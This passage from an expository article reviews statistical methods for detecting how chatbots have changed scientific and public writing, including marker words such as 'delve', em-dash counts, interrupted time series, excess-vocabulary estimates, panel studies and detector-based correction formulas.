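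After their initial rise, some marker words became less frequent, as the verb "delve" did in 2025. Upward and downward changes in frequency cancel out, so the test will tend to indicate drift even if one force raised a word's frequency and another lowered it.

Very rare words cause a different problem. Newberry and colleagues included "telled" on a longer list of possible cases of selection. After the first three periods, it occurs only four times in the corpus. The test can't handle a share of zero, so they entered a count of one wherever the count was zero. The share of "telled" therefore moved up and down mostly because "told" became more or less common. A marker word that hardly appears before 2023 could easily give a similar false signal.

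Guerrero Montero and colleagues' method should work better for rare words and sudden changes, but it also treats sampling error as drift, so small samples will tend to hide selection. The basic forms of both methods also assume that N is constant. *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies* (Nishino 2013) shows how geneticists can relax this assumption for the Frequency Increment Test by using other genes as a reference. A linguist could try using pairs of words that models use about as often as people do as the reference, since these should fluctuate with the corpus but not respond to chatbots.

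A reference series can't show who is producing the words. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (Area, Moreno-Sandoval and Porta-Zamorano, 2026) separates a word's count into how many people use it, how often they use it and how likely the corpus is to record them. Ten authors who each use "delve" once produce the same total as one author who uses it ten times, perhaps by pasting from a chatbot. The paper also shows that while a word is still rare, its curve depends mainly on how much faster people adopt it than drop it. A word that many people try and abandon can follow almost the same curve as one that a few people adopt for good. Researchers need repeated observations of the same people to distinguish the two cases.

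### When ordinary change looks like AI

Most estimates of how much text models have written use human writing from before ChatGPT as the baseline. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, tested what happens as that baseline ages. They applied a widely used method for estimating the share of model-written sentences in a collection, with abstracts from 2010 as its examples of human writing. The method estimated that 2.3% of sentences in human abstracts from 2010 were model-written. For abstracts from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, the estimate was 15.1%, though the true figure must have been close to zero.

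So a decade of ordinary change was enough to make human scientists look like heavy users of AI. Some of this change may not be drift in the strict sense, since new topics, a different mix of authors and real changes in fashion would have the same effect.

The model that supplied the examples of AI writing may also have contributed. It was trained on text written well after 2010, so its versions of the 2010 abstracts probably combined the model's typical wording with wording that scientists had adopted since then. An estimator trained on those versions could not distinguish the two.

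Ten years is a longer gap than in most studies. If the error had built up evenly, it would have grown by about 1.3 percentage points a year, so an estimator trained on 2021 abstracts would overstate the figure for 2024 by about four points more than it did for 2021. That matters much more if the estimate is 6% than if it is 30%. The error may not grow evenly, though, and the last writing known to be free of chatbots becomes a worse guide to how people write now with each year that passes.

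### Trends that began before chatbots

Some changes have a clear direction and began long before ChatGPT. Rudnicka (2023), in *Can Grammarly and ChatGPT accelerate language change?*, looks at one of them, the move towards concise prose. Sentences in American magazines became about ten words shorter between the start of the nineteenth century and the start of the twenty-first. "In order to", which writers can often replace with "to", fell from about 96 uses per million words in the 1910s to 52 in the 2000s. Rudnicka links the shortening of sentences to mass literacy, competition among newspapers and new habits of punctuation.

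Writing tools now also remove "in order to", which people had already begun to use less. Rudnicka took 100 sentences containing the phrase from a corpus of American English, accepted every change that Grammarly suggested, and separately asked ChatGPT to make the sentences better. Grammarly removed the phrase from all 100 and ChatGPT from 95. The average sentence shrank from 17.6 words to 14.9 with Grammarly and 14.4 with ChatGPT, mostly because "in order" was gone. Because every original sentence contained the phrase, the experiment couldn't show how often ChatGPT adds it to sentences that lack it, but the results do show that these tools could speed up the decline.

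"In order to" declined by an average of about 0.7% a year between the 1910s and the 2000s, so a further fall after 2022 would be no surprise. Chatbots could account only for a fall beyond what that trend would have produced. Ruling out random drift wouldn't show that chatbots were responsible, because something was already favouring shorter phrases. The researcher needs to know whether that pressure became stronger after ChatGPT arrived.

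Guerrero Montero and colleagues look for such a change by letting N and s take different values before and after an unknown date, then finding the date that best fits the data. They tested this on Spanish spelling reforms, using five sets of 16 to 27 words and five-year periods. For every set, the method placed the main change within 12 years of the official reform. For example, the Spanish academy ordered the replacement of "ss" by "s" in 1763, and the method dated it to 1775.

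In two of the five sets, the old spelling was already disappearing quickly before the academy acted, and the estimated force against it was weaker afterwards. Anyone who knew only the date of the reform and that the old spelling eventually disappeared would give the academy too much credit. People who write about ChatGPT's influence could make the same mistake with words that were already becoming more common in 2020.

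An error of up to 12 years is small in a study of spelling since the eighteenth century, but chatbots have been in wide use for only four years. Researchers know when ChatGPT came out, though, so they can use an interrupted time series, a regression that tests whether a trend's level or slope changed at that date.

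## Breaks in the trend of written language

A known release date allows a stronger test than the search for steady pressure, because it fixes in advance when usage should change. If use of a word was growing before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and kept growing at the same pace, an interrupted time series analysis shows no break, however common the word has become by 2026. A simple comparison of earlier and later papers, like Miletić and Falk's, would count that word as having changed.

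### The regression

The usual equation is

y_t = b0 + b1·t + b2·I_t + b3·T_t + e_t

Here y_t is the frequency of the word in month t. I_t is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards. T_t is 0 before the release and then counts the months since. The coefficient b0 is the starting level, and b1 is the monthly slope before the release. The jump at the release is b2. The change in slope is b3, so the later slope is b1 + b3. The last term, e_t, is the difference between the word's frequency in month t and the line.

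Suppose a word starts at 10 uses per 100,000 words and gains 0.1 a month for 40 months. At the release it jumps by 2 and then gains 0.4 a month, so b3 is 0.3. A year later its frequency is 10 + (0.1 × 52) + 2 + (0.3 × 12) = 20.8. The counterfactual is 15.2, the frequency the word would have reached on the old trend. The jump accounts for 2 of the 5.6 difference, and the steeper slope accounts for the other 3.6.

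### Four collections of preprints

Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, fitted this equation to 638,937 preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. Three of their four collections come from the server arXiv and cover artificial intelligence (403,247 records), statistics (115,255) and quantitative biology (38,424) from January 2015 to April 2026. The fourth comes from the medical server medRxiv and has 82,011 records from June 2019 onwards. They measured 76 features of the abstracts, from single words to sentence structure, and accounted for the fact that neighbouring months tend to resemble each other.

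To compare such different features, they converted b3 to a yearly figure and divided it by the standard deviation of the monthly values before the release. In the invented example, b3 is 3.6 a year, so a standard deviation of 1.2 would give a score of 3. A feature that hardly varied before 2022 can therefore get a high score from a small change.

The word "across" had the largest consistent change: 6.10 standard deviations a year in AI abstracts, 3.88 in both statistics and quantitative biology, and 3.10 in medicine. The em dash scored between 1.45 and 2.84 on the same measure. The words in abstracts also got longer, which lowered the abstracts' scores on standard readability formulas.

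The syntactic measure is the depth of the most deeply nested sentence in an abstract. In "results of a study of nurses", "nurses" depends on the second "of", which depends on "study", which depends on the first "of", which depends on "results". That makes five layers, whereas "nurse study results" has three. The slope of this measure changed by −2.13 in AI abstracts and by between −1.31 and −1.88 elsewhere. In AI abstracts, "the" and similar words in phrases like "of the interface" also fell from 40.6 to 24.5 per 1,000 words. This resembles the move towards "user interface adaptation" in the CHI papers, although Hubarava and Ineichen didn't check whether one construction was replacing the other.

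"Delve" shows no lasting change in slope, although its use rose steeply after the release and then fell. The regression fits one straight line to the whole period after the release, and the best line through a peak like that starts high and slopes downwards. The estimate for AI abstracts is therefore −5.52, but it is too uncertain to be significant after correction for the number of tests. One of the sharpest rises in the data is not visible from b3 alone.

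Hubarava and Ineichen therefore added a second measure, counterfactual excess. They fitted a line to the months before the release, extended it through 2023 and 2024, and averaged the difference between the observed values and that line. These results for AI abstracts show that the two measures can disagree completely.

| Feature | Change in slope, per year | Average excess, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
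| "across" | 6.10 | 3.50 |
| Em dash | 2.35 | −0.21 (not significant) |
| Sentence depth | −2.13 | −0.63 (not significant) |
| "delve" | −5.52 (not significant) | 12.90 |
| "underscore" | 4.25 (not significant) | 19.16 |

Both columns are in standard deviations of the monthly values before the release. The em dash has a steeper slope but no excess in 2023 and 2024, so most of its rise probably came later. That fits the jump in dashes that Kosch and colleagues found at CHI in 2026.

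Hubarava and Ineichen sorted each collection into up to ten topics and found similar shifts across topics, including ones unrelated to language models. The shifts were less consistent in titles. In quantitative biology, only 51% of the features changed in the same direction in titles as in abstracts, about what would be expected by chance.

### Excess words and the 13.5% estimate

Dmitry Kobak and colleagues used a gap of this kind to estimate how many papers a language model had helped write or edit. The final version of *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, published in *Science Advances* in July 2025, covers 15.1 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024. Its basic measure is the share of abstracts that contain a given word at least once.

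The predicted share of abstracts containing a word in 2024 was its 2022 share plus twice the rise from 2021 to 2022. A word found in 4.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 4.3% in 2022 would have a predicted share of 4.9%. If a word's share fell between those years, the prediction was its 2022 share. This is higher than a continued decline would give, so any excess over the prediction is smaller.

The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. If people would have used the word at the expected rate without a model, then a model must have processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. The true figure could be much higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding "potential".

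Counting a group of words together detects more of these abstracts than counting a single word. Kobak and colleagues found a gap of 13.6 percentage points for abstracts with at least one of 291 rarer marker words, and 13.4 points for abstracts with at least one of ten common words, including "across", "crucial" and "insights". They took the average, 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, as their lower bound, which amounts to at least 200,000 papers a year.

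They also ran the method on earlier years to see how large a gap can arise without chatbots. From 2013 to 2019, no single word exceeded its expected share by more than one point. Even the pandemic had a smaller effect by this measure: four words for Covid and its virus together had a gap of 6.9 points in 2021. Longer abstracts could raise the share of almost every word, but *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) found little sign of that. Gray projected that 87,318 abstracts would contain one of a set of control words in 2024, and 89,617 did.

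### The figures for 2025

The 13.5% estimate is for 2024. For 2025, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimate that a model helped with 53% of biomedical abstracts, and with 68% in December. For complete papers, where help with any section counts, the December estimate is 89%.

Part of the increase comes from a better formula. Suppose a model processed a share β of the abstracts. If a word appears in a share h of the abstracts written without a model and a share m of the others, its overall share is

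q = (1 − β)h + βm

which gives β = (q − h)/(m − h). Nobody knows m, but it can't exceed 1, so β must be at least (q − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. The plain gap is 17 points, while the new formula gives 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. The plain gap is too low because a model also edits abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway, and those add nothing to the excess.

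With a large enough set of marker words, nearly every processed abstract contains at least one, so m is close to 1. Holzwarth and colleagues then treat the bound as an estimate of the true share. For 2024, this gives 31% of abstracts instead of 13.5%. They attribute the difference to the formula, though they also used a smaller collection of open-access papers.

In a simulation with invented documents, their method estimated the true share to within two percentage points. But they gave the simulated human writers the same word frequencies before and after chatbots arrived. The simulation therefore tests the formula, not the harder task of predicting how people would have written in 2025.

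### How far a trend can be extended

A straight-line projection is reasonable for a year or two, but less so after that. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) applied the excess-word method to 398,296 Korean abstracts and, to measure how quickly the errors grow, also ran it on years before ChatGPT, when the true effect was zero. With the trend based on two years of data, the false excess for any style word was at most 1.4 points one year ahead and 6.3 points four years ahead.

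Most of these errors came from very common words, whose share can normally fluctuate by several points. When Lee counted only words at least 1.5 times as frequent as expected, the largest false excess four years ahead fell to 2.2 points. The largest actual excess in 2026 was 16.1 points, from a verb meaning "suggest" that appeared in 21.4% of abstracts instead of the expected 5.3%. An error in the trend line could hardly explain an excess that large, though it could explain much of a three-point gap.

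The new formula is more sensitive to such errors when the marker words were already common. Words from one set of 251 appeared in 83% of complete biomedical papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025. If the share among human-written papers had stayed at 83%, the formula would give an estimate of 71%, close to the 68% that Holzwarth and colleagues report for this set. If that share had risen five points to 88%, the estimate would be 58%, which is 13 points lower.

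### Other events and other dates

Anything else that changed scientific writing at the end of 2022 would produce the same break. Hubarava and Ineichen mention machine translation, new editorial practices and fashion. The pandemic is a particular problem for medRxiv, whose trend before ChatGPT is based mostly on records from the Covid years. The arXiv collections go back to 2015 and mostly show changes in the same direction, so the pandemic is a poor explanation for the whole pattern.

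The mix of writers may also have changed. The four collections contain more records from 2023 to April 2026 than from all earlier years. Sorting abstracts by topic doesn't correct for newcomers who write differently.

To check the date, Hubarava and Ineichen moved the break to January 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. For "across" in AI abstracts, the slope changed by 2.98, 3.65, 4.19 and 4.80 at these false dates, compared with 6.10 at the real one. The real date gave the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons. Hubarava and Ineichen take the changes at the false dates as a sign that some drift was already under way. That may be right, but if the regression runs to 2026, the change measured at a 2021 break will also include part of a change that came later.

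All the false dates were also earlier than the release. If usage had shifted in mid-2023, November 2022 would probably still have beaten the false dates from 2018 to 2021. The test is therefore good evidence against an earlier cause, but much weaker evidence that the shift began in November 2022.

There is little reason to expect a break in one month, since people took up chatbots gradually and papers take time to appear. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports that "enhance" appeared in 3.2% of abstracts from the publisher MDPI in 2022, 4.9% in 2023, 8.9% in 2024 and 11.6% in 2025. A rise like this affects the slope of the trend more than the immediate jump.

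In Korean, the change came much later. Lee found no excess in 2023 and a clear rise only from the second half of 2024, which may help explain why Juzek's comparison of news up to 2024 showed no increase in Korean. A regression with its break fixed at November 2022 could still show a steeper slope after the break in Lee's data, but it would date the change almost two years too early.

The delay is also evidence against attributing the rise to a change in who was publishing or what they studied. Most of these articles also have an English abstract, and the rise began a year earlier in the English abstracts. An article's two abstracts share their authors, journal and subject, so such a change should have affected both at about the same time.

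Later model releases give researchers more dates at which to test for a break. A Korean verb meaning "contribute" fell from 11.9% of abstracts in 2025 to 7.8% in 2026. When Lee asked models to write abstracts from 2019 titles, an OpenAI model from 2024 used the verb in 77% of them, while two OpenAI models from 2026 used it in only 5% and 6%. Lee had selected this verb and others because their use peaked early, so we should expect some later fall. Still, it isn't obvious why a general change in Korean academic taste would happen when one model replaced another.

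### Words chosen because they rose

Kobak and colleagues measured the increase in the same abstracts they had used to choose their marker words. Some words will have been selected partly by luck, which inflates the measured increase. Lee checked for this by choosing words in one half of the journals and measuring them in the other. The 2026 figure was 16.3 points, almost the same as the 16.1 for all the journals together, so such luck matters little in a collection that large. But splitting the journals can't remove the effect of a fashion that spread through all of them.

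Hubarava and Ineichen took much of their vocabulary list from earlier studies of marker words, including the one by Kobak and colleagues. "Across" was already on the list of ten common words, so finding that it also rose in preprints is partly a replication. The changes in word length and sentence depth provide more independent evidence, because nobody had selected those features for their rise in the excess-word study.

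### People or models

Together, these studies make it very likely that scientific writing changed direction after chatbots became available, and that ordinary drift doesn't explain the change. The timing doesn't show whether models wrote the text or people adopted the models' words, and Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate the two. They expect such uptake by people to be much smaller and slower, which is plausible, but their data can't show it.

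This affects the lower bound. If writers working unaided had supplied 2 of the 5.2 extra percentage points for "potential", the lower bound from that word would fall to 3.2% of abstracts processed by a model. Lee therefore calls the Korean figures conditional, because they measure processing by models only if no one produced the extra words without a model. Holzwarth and colleagues note that people may also avoid well-known marker words, which would lower the estimate.

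A Korean word meaning "structural" rose from about 2% of abstracts in 2019 to 15% in 2026, one of the largest increases in Lee's data. Yet none of the five models Lee tested used it in more than 6% of abstracts, whether drafting, polishing, rewriting or translating. Korean researchers may be using other models or prompts that produce the word more often, or they may be picking it up from one another.

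## Who changes, and in what order

A yearly percentage for Korean abstracts can't show whether established authors started using the word for "structural" in mid-career or newcomers already used it when they began publishing. Variationists try to find out by breaking a trend down by speaker, and then by the contexts in which people use the form. Both breakdowns can rule out explanations that fit the overall curve.

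### Trend studies, panels and apparent time

A trend study draws a new sample from the same population at each date, as most studies of scientific abstracts do, while a panel study returns to the same people. Panels are slow and expensive, so linguists have often recorded people of different ages at one date instead. If people keep the speech habits they formed when young, a 70-year-old today speaks roughly as young people did fifty years ago, and the differences between age groups show how the language changed over time. Linguists call this reading of the age pattern "apparent time".

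Sankoff and Wagner (2006), in *Age-grading in retrograde movement*, insist that apparent time is an interpretation, because the same age pattern can arise when people change as they get older while the community stays the same. They adapt a scheme from Labov that sets out the possibilities.

| Labov's term | Do individuals change? | Does the community change? | Age groups at one date |
|---|---|---|---|
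| Stability | No | No | Alike |
| Age-grading | Yes | No | Steady rise or fall with age |
| Generational change | No | Yes | Steady rise or fall with age |
| Communal change | Yes | Yes | Alike |

The age pattern can be very misleading, as it is in Montreal French. Speakers there express the future either with a verb ending or with the verb for "go", as in English "I'm going to apply". The verb-ending form fell from about 38% of futures in nineteenth-century Quebec speech to about 20% in the twentieth century. In 1971, younger Montrealers used the "go" form more than older ones, which looks like a continuation of that change.

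But researchers interviewed 60 of the 1971 speakers again in 1984, and Sankoff and Wagner found no significant difference between the two years. All seven speakers in the highest occupational group used the "go" form less as they aged, against the historical trend, while the ten in the lowest group hardly changed as a group. In a later paper on the same panel, *Age grading in the Montréal French inflected future* (2011), Wagner and Sankoff explain that they had expected speakers not to change as they aged, because the age pattern matched the historical record so well.

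Adults can also adopt a change in progress. The Montreal "r" was shifting from the tip of the tongue to the back of the mouth, and about a third of the adults who mostly used the old "r" in 1971 mostly used the new one by 1984. In such cases, apparent time shows the right direction of change but underestimates its speed, because some older speakers no longer talk as they did when they were young.

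### When every age group changes at once

Chatbots reached adults of all ages within a few years, so any uptake of their wording could easily be communal. Suppose that every age group chose "delve into" over its alternatives 5% of the time in 2022 and 10% of the time in 2026. A linguist who compared age groups in 2026 would find no difference between them and might well conclude that usage had not changed, although it had doubled.

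The opposite mistake is also possible. If younger people used chatbots more, the 2026 survey might show 15% among people in their twenties and 7% among people in their sixties. That would look like a change spread over forty years, even if all of it happened after 2022. Sampling the same age groups in both years would avoid both mistakes, and the individuals needn't be the same.

The speed of the rise is evidence against a purely generational change. The rate of "delve" in PubMed rose about fifteenfold between 2020 and early 2024. If newcomers wrote 40% of the later abstracts and everyone else kept their old habits, the newcomers would have to use "delve" about 35 times as often as authors did in 2020. It is much more likely that abstracts by established authors changed too, either because the authors changed their habits or because a chatbot was editing their drafts.

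### Em dashes in Congress

Press releases from members of the US Congress name the office that issued them, so a researcher can follow the same offices from year to year. Czuma (2026), in *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, counted em dashes in 146,239 releases from 480 offices. The main count includes only unspaced dashes. Associated Press style, which is standard in American press writing, puts spaces around em dashes, so the unspaced form was fairly uncommon to begin with. The table gives the rate of unspaced dashes per 1,000 characters.

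| Year | All offices | The 224 offices present in every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2022 | 0.104 | 0.091 |
| 2023 | 0.105 | 0.107 |
| 2024 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| 2025 | 0.217 | 0.192 |

The overall dash rate was nearly flat for four years, then about doubled in 2025. Offices that first appeared in 2025 used more dashes than the others (0.267), but they explain very little of the jump. Between 2024 and 2025, the rate grew by a factor of 1.87 across all offices and 1.86 in the closed panel of 224. Among 262 offices with at least ten releases in both 2021–2022 and 2023–2025, 75.6% used more dashes in the later period. Hyphens stayed at about the same rate throughout, so writers or software weren't simply turning hyphens into dashes.

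A changing mix of offices is therefore a poor explanation for the rise in dash use. But staff can change within an office, and the 2025 figures coincide with a new Congress and a new administration, when many offices may have hired new press staff. Dash use grew about 1.9-fold in continuing offices of both parties, which is evidence against an explanation limited to the incoming majority but doesn't rule out new staff. Czuma makes no claim about the cause and leaves open whether new staff brought the habit or existing staff adopted new tools.

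Czuma preregistered the analysis, but one of the registered checks failed. Press releases often open with a place name and a dash, which the software was supposed to remove before counting. Czuma had allowed for a leftover dash in at most 2% of releases, but about 5% had one. The leftovers are mostly spaced dashes, which the main count ignores, and they were more common in 2021 than in 2025, so they are very unlikely to have caused the rise. Czuma still calls the result exploratory.

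The registered comparison of 2023–2025 with 2021–2022 also gives a lower ratio of 1.55, just above the 1.5 that Czuma had set as the threshold for a change of practical importance. Giving each year equal weight reduces the ratio to 1.43, below the threshold. This shortfall matters less than it may seem, because both ratios average the 2025 jump with 2023 and 2024, when almost nothing changed.

That delay is harder to explain. "Underscore" and other marker words began to rise in the same releases in 2023 and 2024, before the dashes did. Czuma suggests that offices waited until models were good enough for routine work. Alternatively, some staff may already have been using chatbots, and the models may have changed. Models' word use does change, and *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer ones have stopped using "delve" and "intricate", once thought typical of ChatGPT.

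### Different parts of the same paper

Czuma had already run a similar study, *em—ergence of the em—dash* (2026), on 69,632 medical preprints from medRxiv. The share of Discussion sections with at least one em dash was 4.0% in 2022, 4.4% in 2023, 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. The median first author contributed only one preprint, so this is in effect a trend study that can't follow people over time. It can still compare sections that the same authors wrote for the same paper.

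Dashes increased more in Discussion sections than in Results sections. Czuma had expected this because authors interpret and persuade in a Discussion, which gives a chatbot more prose to work on. A word processor that changed punctuation automatically should have affected the sections more evenly. However, the difference could also have arisen if authors had picked up the dash themselves and found it more useful for arguing than for listing results.

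The share of Acknowledgements with a dash rose from 0.22% before ChatGPT's release to 0.46% afterwards. Czuma treats this as essentially no increase, and it is tiny in percentage points. But the share still doubled, while the share of Discussions with a dash grew 2.7-fold over the same periods. The two sections therefore changed very differently in percentage points but rather similarly in relative terms.

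Czuma also found that 3.6% of the 2025 preprints declared that a generative model had helped with the manuscript. Dashes appeared in the Discussions of 32.1% of these preprints and 19.9% of the others. The figure for all papers was about 4% before 2023, so dashes had become much more common even in papers that declared no help. This could reflect undisclosed help, uptake or both. Another 57 preprints explicitly denied using a model, and 24.6% of those had dashes. If the denials are true, that suggests uptake, but the sample is very small and the software that searched for declarations was only moderately accurate.

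### Authors writing in a second language

*Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of authors across 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024. The main comparison is between 2.47 million articles by authors with Chinese names at Chinese institutions and 331,000 by authors with English names at American or British ones. It subtracts the English group's change in 2024 from the Chinese group's, a method called difference-in-differences. One version also compares first authors with themselves over time, which makes it a kind of panel study.

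Relative to the English group, the Chinese group's words became about 0.1 characters longer on average, and its sentences and clauses became shorter. Japanese and Korean authors showed similar changes, Indian and Italian authors showed weaker ones, and German and French authors showed little consistent change. Lin and colleagues link this order to how much each language differs from English. This reading is reasonable, but it rests on a handful of countries that differ in many other ways. Names and institutions are also only a rough guide to an author's first language, and the software that classified the names is right about 85% of the time.

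To test the effects of model editing, researchers had ChatGPT and three other models polish 1,000 abstracts that Chinese authors had published in 2020. The polished versions had longer words and simpler sentence structure. Polishing changed abstracts by native English authors in the same direction, so the gap between the groups can't exist just because native speakers already wrote like models.

Authors whose languages are further from English may need more editing. They may also spend more time with chatbots and absorb more of what they see. These two explanations are hard to separate, because somebody who runs every draft through a chatbot has both the need and the exposure. Exposure through reading journals seems less likely to explain the gap, since a chemist in Lyon and one in Nanjing read many of the same papers. Lin and colleagues tried to measure chatbot use directly with detectors,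 classifiers that estimate whether a model wrote a text, but found them unreliable on scientific prose.

In the Korean journals Lee studied, English abstracts began to change about a year before the Korean abstracts of the same articles. The scholars presumably needed more help with English, which suggests that editing accounted for much of the early change. They may also have seen more chatbot English than chatbot Korean, which could explain part of the difference. Difficulty with a foreign language can't be the whole explanation, because the Korean abstracts eventually changed too. The gap between Chinese and English authors should mostly disappear when both groups write unaided if editing is responsible for it, but some should remain if Chinese authors have absorbed more from chatbots.

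### The constant-rate hypothesis

Variationists also compare linguistic contexts. *Reflexes of Grammar in Patterns of Language Change* (Kroch, 1989) proposed that when one grammatical form replaces another, the new form spreads at the same rate in every context. The linguist C.-J. Bailey had assumed that a form spreads fastest where it is already most common. Kroch's main evidence against this was the rise of "do" in sentences such as "Do you know?", where earlier English had "Know you?".

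Kroch measures the rate with the logistic curve, the usual mathematical version of the S-shaped curve. If p is the new form's share at time t, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = k + st

The left-hand side is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the new form. It turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line with slope s. The constant k sets the starting level and can differ between contexts, so the new form may be common in one kind of sentence and rare in another on the same date. The hypothesis is that s is the same in every context, because speakers are changing a single underlying choice.

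This suggests a possible test for model-written text. Suppose, using invented figures, that people choose a form 2% of the time in one context and 20% in another. Then 10% of the text starts to come from a model that uses the form 60% of the time in both. The form's share rises to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8% in the first context and to 24% in the second.

| | Rarer context | Commoner context |
|---|---|---|
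| Before | 2% | 20% |
| After, with 10% model-written text | 7.8% | 24% |
| Change in the logit | 1.42 | 0.23 |
| After a single human change of 0.23 | 2.5% | 24% |

On the logit scale, the model-written text moves the rarer context about six times as far as the more common one, whereas a single human change would move both about equally. A researcher who knew only that the more common context had gone from 20% to 24% could therefore tell the two explanations apart by checking the rarer one, which would be at 7.8% if the cause were model-written text and 2.5% if it were a single human change.

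The calculation assumes that the model uses the form equally often in both contexts. This is doubtful, because models learn from human writing and probably pick up some of its sensitivity to context. If the model's odds of using the form were instead six times a person's in each context, it would use the form 10.9% of the time in the context where people use it less and 60% in the context where they use it more. The logit changes would then be 0.38 and 0.23, which would be hard to tell apart in a modest sample. The researcher would have to measure the model's rate in each context and repeat this for each new model, since preferences for words such as "delve" don't last.

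The test also assumes that models write the same share of the text in both contexts. If they write 10% of the text in the more common context but only 1% in the rarer one, the logit changes are 0.23 and 0.26, close to the equal shifts that a single human change would produce. The medRxiv dashes may be an example. Their logit rose by about 1.09 in Discussions and 0.74 in Acknowledgements. If models had written the same share of both sections, it would have risen much more in Acknowledgements, where dashes are rarer. But authors probably don't use chatbots to polish their acknowledgements very often, so the lack of a larger rise there is hardly evidence that people changed their own habits. Kroch's equation also describes a choice between two forms, and whether a section contains a dash is not such a choice.

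There are doubts about the hypothesis itself. Kauhanen (2023), in *Grammar competition, speaker models and rates of change*, points out that failing to find different slopes doesn't prove they are equal, and that it isn't clear why a single change should produce equal slopes at all. One alternative that Kauhanen examines gives speakers one underlying probability P, which each context raises or lowers by a fixed bias b:

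p = P + bP(1 − P)

If P rises from 10% to 20%, a context with a bias of −0.8 goes from 2.8% to 7.2%, and one with a bias of +0.8 goes from 17.2% to 32.8%. These are logit changes of 0.99 and 0.85, so even one human change could produce slightly unequal slopes, though the gap would be much smaller than the one between 1.42 and 0.23. Kroch's evidence also came entirely from grammar, so the choice between "adaptation of the user interface" and "user interface adaptation" is a better candidate for the test than that between "delve into" and "examine".

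Human uptake could also look like a mixture. If a speaker copies remembered phrases at random, and a tenth of those phrases came from a chatbot, the speaker will reproduce the figures in the table without pasting anything. A big shift in the rarer context would therefore be good evidence that the form came from models, but people could have learned it and used it themselves.

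## Separating model-written text from changed human usage

Any recent collection of papers or web pages mixes human and model-written text, so the formula that Holzwarth and colleagues used for the share of abstracts containing a word also works for the word's rate. If a is the share of text from models, m is the rate at which models use a word and h is the rate at which people use it, then

observed rate = a × m + (1 − a) × h

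Suppose people used a word 10 times per million words before chatbots, models use it 200 times per million, and a researcher now observes a rate of 29. To find out whether people have changed, the researcher solves for h:

h = (observed rate − a × m) / (1 − a)

| Share of model-written text | Uses per million that come from models | Human rate | Change in human usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 16 | 14.1 | Up 41% |
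| 10% | 20 | 10.0 | None |
| 12% | 24 | 5.7 | Down 43% |

An error of two percentage points in a can make unchanged human usage look like a large rise or a large fall. The estimate also depends on the model rate, m. With a at 10%, lowering m from 200 to 180 would imply that human usage rose by 22%.

The estimated human rate is most sensitive to a for the words that make the best markers. If models used the word only 20 times per million and the observed rate were 11, lowering a from 10% to 8% would raise the estimated human rate only from 10 to 10.2. But that word would be poorly suited to detecting uptake, because chatbot users would hardly see it more often than anyone else.

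### Estimating the share from word counts

Every word in a collection has the same a, so a researcher can try to estimate it from many words at once. *Beyond Via* does this with arXiv abstracts. The team had several models rewrite 2,000 abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, to see how often each model used each word. They estimated the human rates by extending each word's 2015–2021 trend, then looked for the mix of human and model text that best fitted the observed frequencies.

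The method finds a by assuming that human usage continued its earlier trend. The more widely used estimator, described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), also starts with one set of word frequencies for human text and another for model text, then finds the value of a that makes the observed documents most probable. Neither method can reveal a change in human usage, because h must be known before either can find a.

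Adding more words doesn't solve this. Suppose people have moved a fraction u of the way from their old rate, h₀, towards the models' rate. Then h = h₀ + u(m − h₀), and the first equation becomes

observed rate = h₀ + [a + (1 − a)u] × (m − h₀)

Word counts measure only the quantity in square brackets. It is 10% if models wrote 10% of the text and human usage didn't change, but also if models wrote 8% and human usage moved 2.2% of the way towards theirs. Every word would have the same expected frequency in both cases, so word counts can't distinguish them.

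People probably wouldn't take up all words equally, though. If they adopted "crucial" but avoided "delve", the bracketed quantity would differ between the two words, which would suggest that pasting wasn't the only cause. But it also differs between words when the researcher has tested the wrong models or prompts.

### Counting pages with a detector

A detector uses much more than a list of words, so it might give a better estimate of *a*. Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center ran the detector Open Pangram on 490,000 English web pages, 10,000 from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. It scores each page from 0 to 1, and they counted pages scoring at least 0.2 as showing signs of AI authorship.

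In July 2026, 10% of the pages did. But many pages in any snapshot are older than ChatGPT, and among pages dated after its release, the figure was 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date, and they may not be typical. Still, *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also found 35% among newly published websites in a sample from the Internet Archive.

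The 10% figure counts flagged pages. It therefore includes human pages that the detector flagged by mistake and leaves out model-written pages that it missed. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, correct for both errors. If p is the true share of model-written pages, s is the share of those pages that the detector catches, and f is the share of human pages that it wrongly flags, then

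flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

This is the mixture equation again, with flags in place of words, and it gives

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

For English text, Visokay and colleagues measured an s of 72.5% and an f of 4.5% for Open Pangram. If the detector flagged a hypothetical 27% of pages, the corrected share would be (0.27 − 0.045)/(0.725 − 0.045), or about 33%.

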